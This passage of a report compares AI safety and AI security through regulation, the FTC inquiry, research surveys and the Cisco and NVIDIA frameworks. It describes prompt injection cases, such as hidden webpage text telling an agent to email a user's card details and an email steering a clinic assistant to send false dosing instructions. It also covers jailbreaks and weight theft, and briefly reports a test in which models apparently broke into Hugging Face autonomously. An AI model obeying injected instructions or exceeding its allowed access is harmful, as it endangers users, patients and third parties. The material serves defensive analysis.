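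The White House AI safety accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies already followed several of the practices, and that such controls do not always work, as the Hugging Face break-in had shown. The outside auditor could be the most valuable addition, provided the auditor can publish failures or report them to somebody with the power to act.

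That same day Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers both a chess program and a model that can design a virus, so it doesn't help officials decide who should deal with either.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

When reporters asked about bad actors, Trump said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would catch them. Duball noticed that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. A day after the signing, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential safety risks. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

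Unlike CAISI and the accord's signatories, the FTC can compel answers. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. According to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, the agency requested documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirms that the subpoenas concern possible violations of consumer protection law. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and people at other AI companies.

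The marketing materials are there because the FTC can act against practices that are deceptive or unfair. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Neither test depends on whether an attacker was involved, so the agency can examine both the leaked mailbox and the wrong dose by asking what the provider promised and who was hurt.

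Consumer protection law fits the pathogen case less well. The people who would die are not the chatbot's customers, and the man who asked for the instructions got what he wanted. The FTC could act if the company had advertised safeguards it did not have. But a company that was honest about its weak safeguards might escape a charge of deception, even though it could be more dangerous than one that exaggerated how strong its safeguards were.

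| Case | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | White House accord | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The slur | Outside its focus | Not on its list | Not mentioned | Only if the provider misled customers |
| The forwarded mailbox | Relevant to its security research | A security vulnerability | Not mentioned | Yes, if customers were misled or unfairly harmed |
| The pathogen | Central | Central | Named | Mainly through false claims about safeguards |
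| The wrong dose | Not named | Not on its list | Only under a broad reading of "alignment" | Yes, on the same terms as the mailbox |
| A model that hacks strangers unprompted | Covered as a risk from the model itself | Its hacking ability, less clearly its behaviour | Named | Possible, but the victims may not be consumers |
| Power to compel | None of its own | None | None | Subpoenas, testimony and lawsuits |

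The FTC thus has the strongest powers of any agency in this table, although the law behind them was written with the least thought for AI. It can also act on everyday errors, which the specialist bodies leave out. But it usually investigates after somebody has made a claim or suffered an injury, whereas CAISI can test a model before its release.

Its political independence is also open to question. The 2025 Action Plan called for a review of FTC actions as part of its effort to remove obstacles to AI. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, now co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force and has accused AI firms of frightening the public to obtain a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic expects disproportionate government scrutiny and has told investors that the inquiry could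 lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models. If the FTC demands design changes, it will need to say which failure they are meant to prevent. A promise about privacy might call for narrower access to customers' mail, while a misleading claim about medical reliability might call for only a truthful advertisement.

A public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which it labels an unfair business practice and a violation of California's law against unauthorised computer access. The group argues that the company cannot defend itself by saying that its models acted autonomously. If a court agrees, a law written for human hackers will apply to an accident that happened during a test.

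## Failures that cross from one category to another

The Hugging Face break-in was an accidental failure at OpenAI and a computer intrusion at Hugging Face. If a company assigns each kind of failure to a separate team, nobody may be responsible for a failure that turns from one kind into another. The strongest argument against strict separation is that harm can still happen when every team does its own job properly. At the clinic, the people who test medical accuracy might never consider an attacker, and the people who guard the mailbox might never consider what a false message could do to a patient.

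### Average cases and worst cases

In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi and colleagues argue that anyone who manages AI risk has to cover both fields, however they define them, mainly because people attack the safeguards too. Training a model to refuse harmful requests works well against people who give up after one refusal, but determined users keep looking for ways around the safeguard, so someone also has to defend it against attack.

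Qi and colleagues argue that a broken guardrail is a security failure even if the output does little harm, and that studying such failures early prepares people for more dangerous models. They are answering a common objection that jailbreaks matter little because the bomb-making advice they extract is naive and impractical. Their argument has become more convincing since 2024, because a jailbroken model can now give serious help with a cyberattack.

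They do not conclude that safety and security are the same. Safety work usually assumes accidents, which are fairly stable over time, so engineers can estimate their frequency from data. Let *L*(*θ*, *x*) be the loss when a system with settings *θ* receives input *x*. Safety engineers choose *θ* to minimise the average loss over ordinary inputs:

minimise over *θ*: E[*L*(*θ*, *x*)].

Security engineers assume an opponent who picks the worst input *a* from the set *A* available to him:

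minimise over *θ*: the maximum of *L*(*θ*, *a*) over all *a* in *A*.

If one ordinary message in a million triggers a fault by accident, the fault will occur about once a day in a service that handles a million messages a day. An attacker who knows how to trigger it can do so every time.

Security and safety can also conflict. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, can make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose it cuts the chance that a stranger's email hijacks the clinic's assistant from 20 to 2 per cent, but raises dosing errors from one in 1,000 answers to two. A security team would be pleased even though the clinic's doctors would see twice as many wrong doses. Somebody has to weigh these effects together, which is a good reason for a shared manager, but that manager needs separate figures for each.

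### Reactors and medical devices

Nuclear safety prevents accidents, and nuclear security stops people who want to cause harm. Qi and colleagues report that negotiators and treaties have handled them separately. When the United States considered helping other countries, it often found safety techniques easier to share, because details of its security could expose weaknesses at its own sites. Negotiators therefore had to specify which of the two they meant, which was harder in Chinese and Russian, where one word covers both. In 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that the two communities would benefit from collaborating more and sharing knowledge.

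The nuclear example therefore supports cooperation between two fields that remain distinct. It applies imperfectly to AI because a chatbot's own customers may attack it, while a reactor's operator can keep most outsiders off the site.

Medical devices show what can happen when people assume that "safety" includes security. American manufacturers had to follow a risk management process for safety, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed a law on it in 2022. Qi and colleagues worry that the same could happen in AI policy if researchers call for "AI safety" rules and mean security as well, while officials used to the narrower meaning leave it out. Qi and colleagues also searched a 2023 technical report on one of Meta's Llama models and found 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", none of them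 about attacks on AI. Word counts are crude evidence, but these fit the concern that using "safety" as a broad term can make it harder to notice when security has been left out.

### A continuum in multimodal systems

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024), treats safety and security as one continuum in multimodal models, which combine text with images, sound or actions. An attack on such a model can begin in a picture and end in an action, and it is hard to say where a safety problem becomes a security problem. In one of the survey's examples, a hotel's website contains instructions, hidden in white text, for a visiting AI agent to email the user's credit card details to an attacker.

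They analyse such attacks with a formula from communications engineering, the Shannon-Hartley theorem:

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

In engineering, *C* is the maximum rate at which a channel can carry information, *B* is its bandwidth, *S* is signal strength and *N* is noise. To compare defences, Sun and colleagues use *C* for the rate at which an attacker can make the system do unauthorised things, *S*/*N* for the strength of the attack on the model, and *B* for the range of actions the system permits. Suppose *B* is 1 and *S*/*N* is 1,000, so *C* is about 10. Halving *S*/*N* through better training lowers *C* only to about 9, while halving *B* through tighter permissions lowers it to about 5.

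Sun and colleagues conclude that limits on the system protect better against strong attacks than improvements to the model. They derive this from the formula, which they offer as an abstraction, so the conclusion depends on whether attacks behave like signals on a line. Their experiments give it some independent support. Cleaning up manipulated images worked less well as the manipulation got stronger, but a filter on the model's output cut successful jailbreaks to below 2.5 per cent. System-level defences can still be unusable if they block too many harmless inputs. One filter against prompt injection stopped nearly every attack but wrongly flagged 69 per cent of harmless inputs, while another stopped every attack and wrongly flagged 1 per cent.

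Within the continuum, Sun and colleagues still class threats to the model as safety failures and threats through the surrounding system as security failures. This makes a jailbreak a safety problem, contrary to Lin and colleagues and Rescorla. The survey's catalogue also consists entirely of attacks, 42 on models and 31 on systems, so it leaves out accidents such as an unintended wrong dose. The continuum describes well how one attack can turn into another, but it gives little reason to merge attacks with accidents.

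### From a stranger's text to a patient's medicine

Suppose the stranger who writes to the clinic wants to hurt patients rather than steal their mail. His email contains hidden text telling the assistant to send patients new instructions for their medicines.

| Step | Category | Owner | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the assistant | Attempted adversarial compromise | The clinic's IT contractor | Pass strangers' mail to an assistant that cannot write to patients |
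| The model obeys and writes a request to send the false instructions | Adversarial compromise, so far only a bad output | The provider's model team | Training to ignore instructions in material the model reads |
| Ordinary software sends the message | Adversarial compromise, now a harmful action | The provider's application team | Hold messages about medicines until a clinician approves them |
| A patient follows the instructions | Harm to health, a safety matter by Khlaaf's test | The clinic's doctors | A quick correction and medical follow-up |

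The model's text became dangerous when software acted on it, and the application team is responsible for that step. But an engineer on that team may not know that a changed dose is more urgent than a changed appointment, so they need a doctor's advice to decide which messages to hold.

The approval step works with or without an attacker, so security and safety teams can share it even though they adopt it for different reasons.

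### From stolen weights to a weapon

Theft of a model's weights is a security failure, which the company's security team tries to prevent by limiting access and using protective hardware. If the weights are stolen, the misuse team loses its safeguards even though it made no mistake. In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk given with Dan Lahav, Nevo (2025) says one reason to secure frontier models is that attackers could otherwise easily bypass their safety measures.

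If someone uses a stolen model to help make a biological weapon, the failure becomes one of catastrophic misuse, and nobody at the company runs a control that still works. The remaining controls belong to outsiders, such as public health agencies and companies that screen orders for biological material. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* warns that theft could undermine alignment work as well as enable misuse, presumably because the thief can retrain the model for other purposes.

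Before any theft, the security team needs the misuse team's assessment of the model. If the model is stolen, the security team has to tell outsiders quickly, because they have the only controls left.

### From a software flaw to a hospital

A model's ability to find flaws in software serves maintainers and criminals alike, so it is not a failure in itself.

| Step | Category | Owner | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
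| A model proves able to find serious flaws in widely used software | A capability | The provider's evaluators | Tests before release, and early warnings to maintainers |
| A criminal asks the model for an attack | Misuse, catastrophic if the attack could be very large | The provider's misuse team | Classifiers, with vetted access for defenders |
| The flaw stays open | A vulnerability in another company's product | The software's maintainers | A repair |
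| The criminal attacks a hospital that has not installed the repair | A security failure that may harm patients | The hospital's IT department | Prompt updates, isolated systems and backups |

Rescorla judges that attackers currently have the advantage and may keep it for some time. One likely reason is that an attacker needs only one unrepaired system, while defenders have to find and repair them all.

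The evaluators, the misuse team and the maintainers need to share what they know, but they do different jobs and need different measures of success.

### Cisco's single structure

Two vendors, Cisco and NVIDIA, have each proposed a framework that covers safety and security together. Cisco sells security products for AI, and NVIDIA wrote its framework with Lakera, which also sells them, so both vendors have an interest in customers wanting one system for every risk.

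*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI security as protecting systems from unauthorised use and from attacks on their availability or integrity, and keeping people accountable for what the systems do. It defines AI safety as helping ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values. The framework puts both into one structure of 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Cisco's own comparison gives the framework full marks on all seven criteria and gives no rival full marks on more than one.

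The structure can record how an attack worked as well as what it produced. A jailbreak that yields hate speech gets one code for the jailbreak and another for the hate speech. Chang and colleagues recommend testing whether various jailbreaks can produce each kind of harmful content. Shared codes could also help companies warn one another about attacks.

Chang and colleagues define an objective as a goal or motive behind adversarial activity, but they put all 25 kinds of harmful content under a single objective. Profanity, weapons information, hallucinations and unauthorised medical advice are therefore all classified as attacker subtechniques. Elsewhere they acknowledge that harmful outputs can occur without an attack, but the framework's codes cannot show this. Cisco also organises the online version by attacker objective and technique. The report describes no test of the framework, and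 Cisco has not finished matching its entries to specific controls.

### How NVIDIA tested its framework

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* treats security failures as causes of safety harms. Prompt injection, for example, can lead an agent to take a dangerous action. NVIDIA and Lakera define "safety" and "security" separately but then say they will use the terms "interchangeably". They are more careful with their data, which they publish in a security part and a safety part.

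The study tested an AI research assistant that searches documents and the web, summarises what it finds, revises the summary and writes a report. The security part ran 21 attacks in each of 22 scenarios, five times each, for 2,310 runs. Each run was scored at three stages, from 0 for a failed attack to 1 for a complete success, which gave 6,930 measurements. For attacks from outside sources, the researchers inserted the hostile text directly into the search results. This showed which stage acted on the text, but not whether an attacker could get the assistant to find it.

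Between the first stage and the last, the average score rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44, when the attack came from the user, but fell from 0.38 to 0.17 when it came through search results. The later stages weakened malicious instructions from search results but gave no protection against a hostile user. An average over all 22 scenarios, eight of which involved hostile users, would have fallen from about 0.39 to 0.27 and hidden the rise in the hostile-user scenarios.

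The safety part had 2,200 requests for harmful content in 11 categories, including profanity, illegal weapons and unauthorised advice. Extra rules in the prompts and a small model that screens content reduced the success rate from 24.0 to 3.7 per cent. In a separate trial against hostile links and phrases in search results, new prompt rules cut the average score by about half, but at least one attack in every scenario still succeeded completely.

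The model that judged the security results matched a person's score exactly on only 76.8 per cent of 99 sampled outputs. The assistant's tools could only search and read, so the tests could not show a bad output turning into a harmful action such as sending mail. NVIDIA and Lakera concentrated on deliberate misuse and did not test accidental failures. The results are useful evidence about attacks on one research assistant, but they do not test the approach of treating attacks and accidents together.

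The clinic's four reports fit into the two frameworks like this:

| Report | Cisco's entry | NVIDIA's entry and severity |
|---|---|---|
| The slur | Jailbreak, with hate speech | Jailbreak: high |
| The forwarded mailbox | Indirect prompt injection, with data theft through an agent's tools | Tool misuse, including prompt injection: high |
| The pathogen | Weapons and CBRN risks | Jailbreak, if he used one, or user harm: high |
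| The wrong dose | Hallucination or unauthorised medical advice, under an attacker's objective | Hallucination: low; or user harm: high |

NVIDIA's severity ratings could place the slur above a tenfold overdose, because NVIDIA rates some failures by how they happened and others by the harm they cause. Another NVIDIA table lists jailbreaks as low-impact risks.

### Two communities with different problems

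People can also agree that they work on "AI security" and mean different things. Farlow (2026) writes in *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* that AI safety researchers and cybersecurity professionals are "optimising for different threat models". The researchers mean protecting people from highly capable AI systems that may not follow human intentions, while the professionals mean protecting their employers from ransomware, data breaches, sabotage, compliance failures and bad publicity.

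The professionals are busy with the problems their employers pay them to solve, and they read different publications and attend different conferences. She does not think they reject the larger worries. She recommends teaching AI safety in the language of security. She also welcomes rules that make companies assess AI risks, because compliance creates budgets for training, and some of the people trained may later work on wider dangers.

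Farlow has worked in Australia's cyber intelligence agency and now runs a paid course on AI security. She discloses that many of the professionals she meets are her customers, so they may be more interested in AI than their colleagues. Her account comes from experience, and nobody has surveyed the two groups to check it. If she is right, a company could put both groups in one "AI security" department and find that each assumed the other was working on the wrong problem.

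### Which kinds of sharing the arguments support

A company can share staff, tools and information between its safety and security work. It can also put all failures into one category, with one severity scale and one measure of success. People who argue for integration often move from sharing resources to using a single category without giving a separate argument for the second step.

Safety and security teams have good reason to share staff. Qi and colleagues show that people who design refusals need help from people who know how attackers adapt, and Microsoft's combined red team found faults of both kinds. Tools can also serve both fields, as the approval step for messages about medicines does. Information has to be shared more widely than staff or tools, because other organisations often hold the last controls against a stolen model or a software flaw. The nuclear example suggests a limit,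 because a detailed account of an unrepaired weakness could help an attacker who obtains it.

Failures that cross categories don't require merging the categories into one. In the three crossings, the owner and the control changed from step to step, and a record labelled only "AI safety incident" would not show who owned each step or which control applied. Lin and colleagues similarly warn that using the terms loosely makes it hard to match a technique to the risk.

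It makes sense to rate the consequences of errors and attacks on the same severity scale. A patient who takes ten times the right dose suffers equally whether the cause was an error or an attack, and a manager with one budget has to compare the two. Their likelihoods still need separate estimates, because the number of ordinary errors does not predict how often attacks will succeed.

Using a single measure of success has the least support, because a change such as adversarial training can reduce successful attacks while increasing wrong doses.
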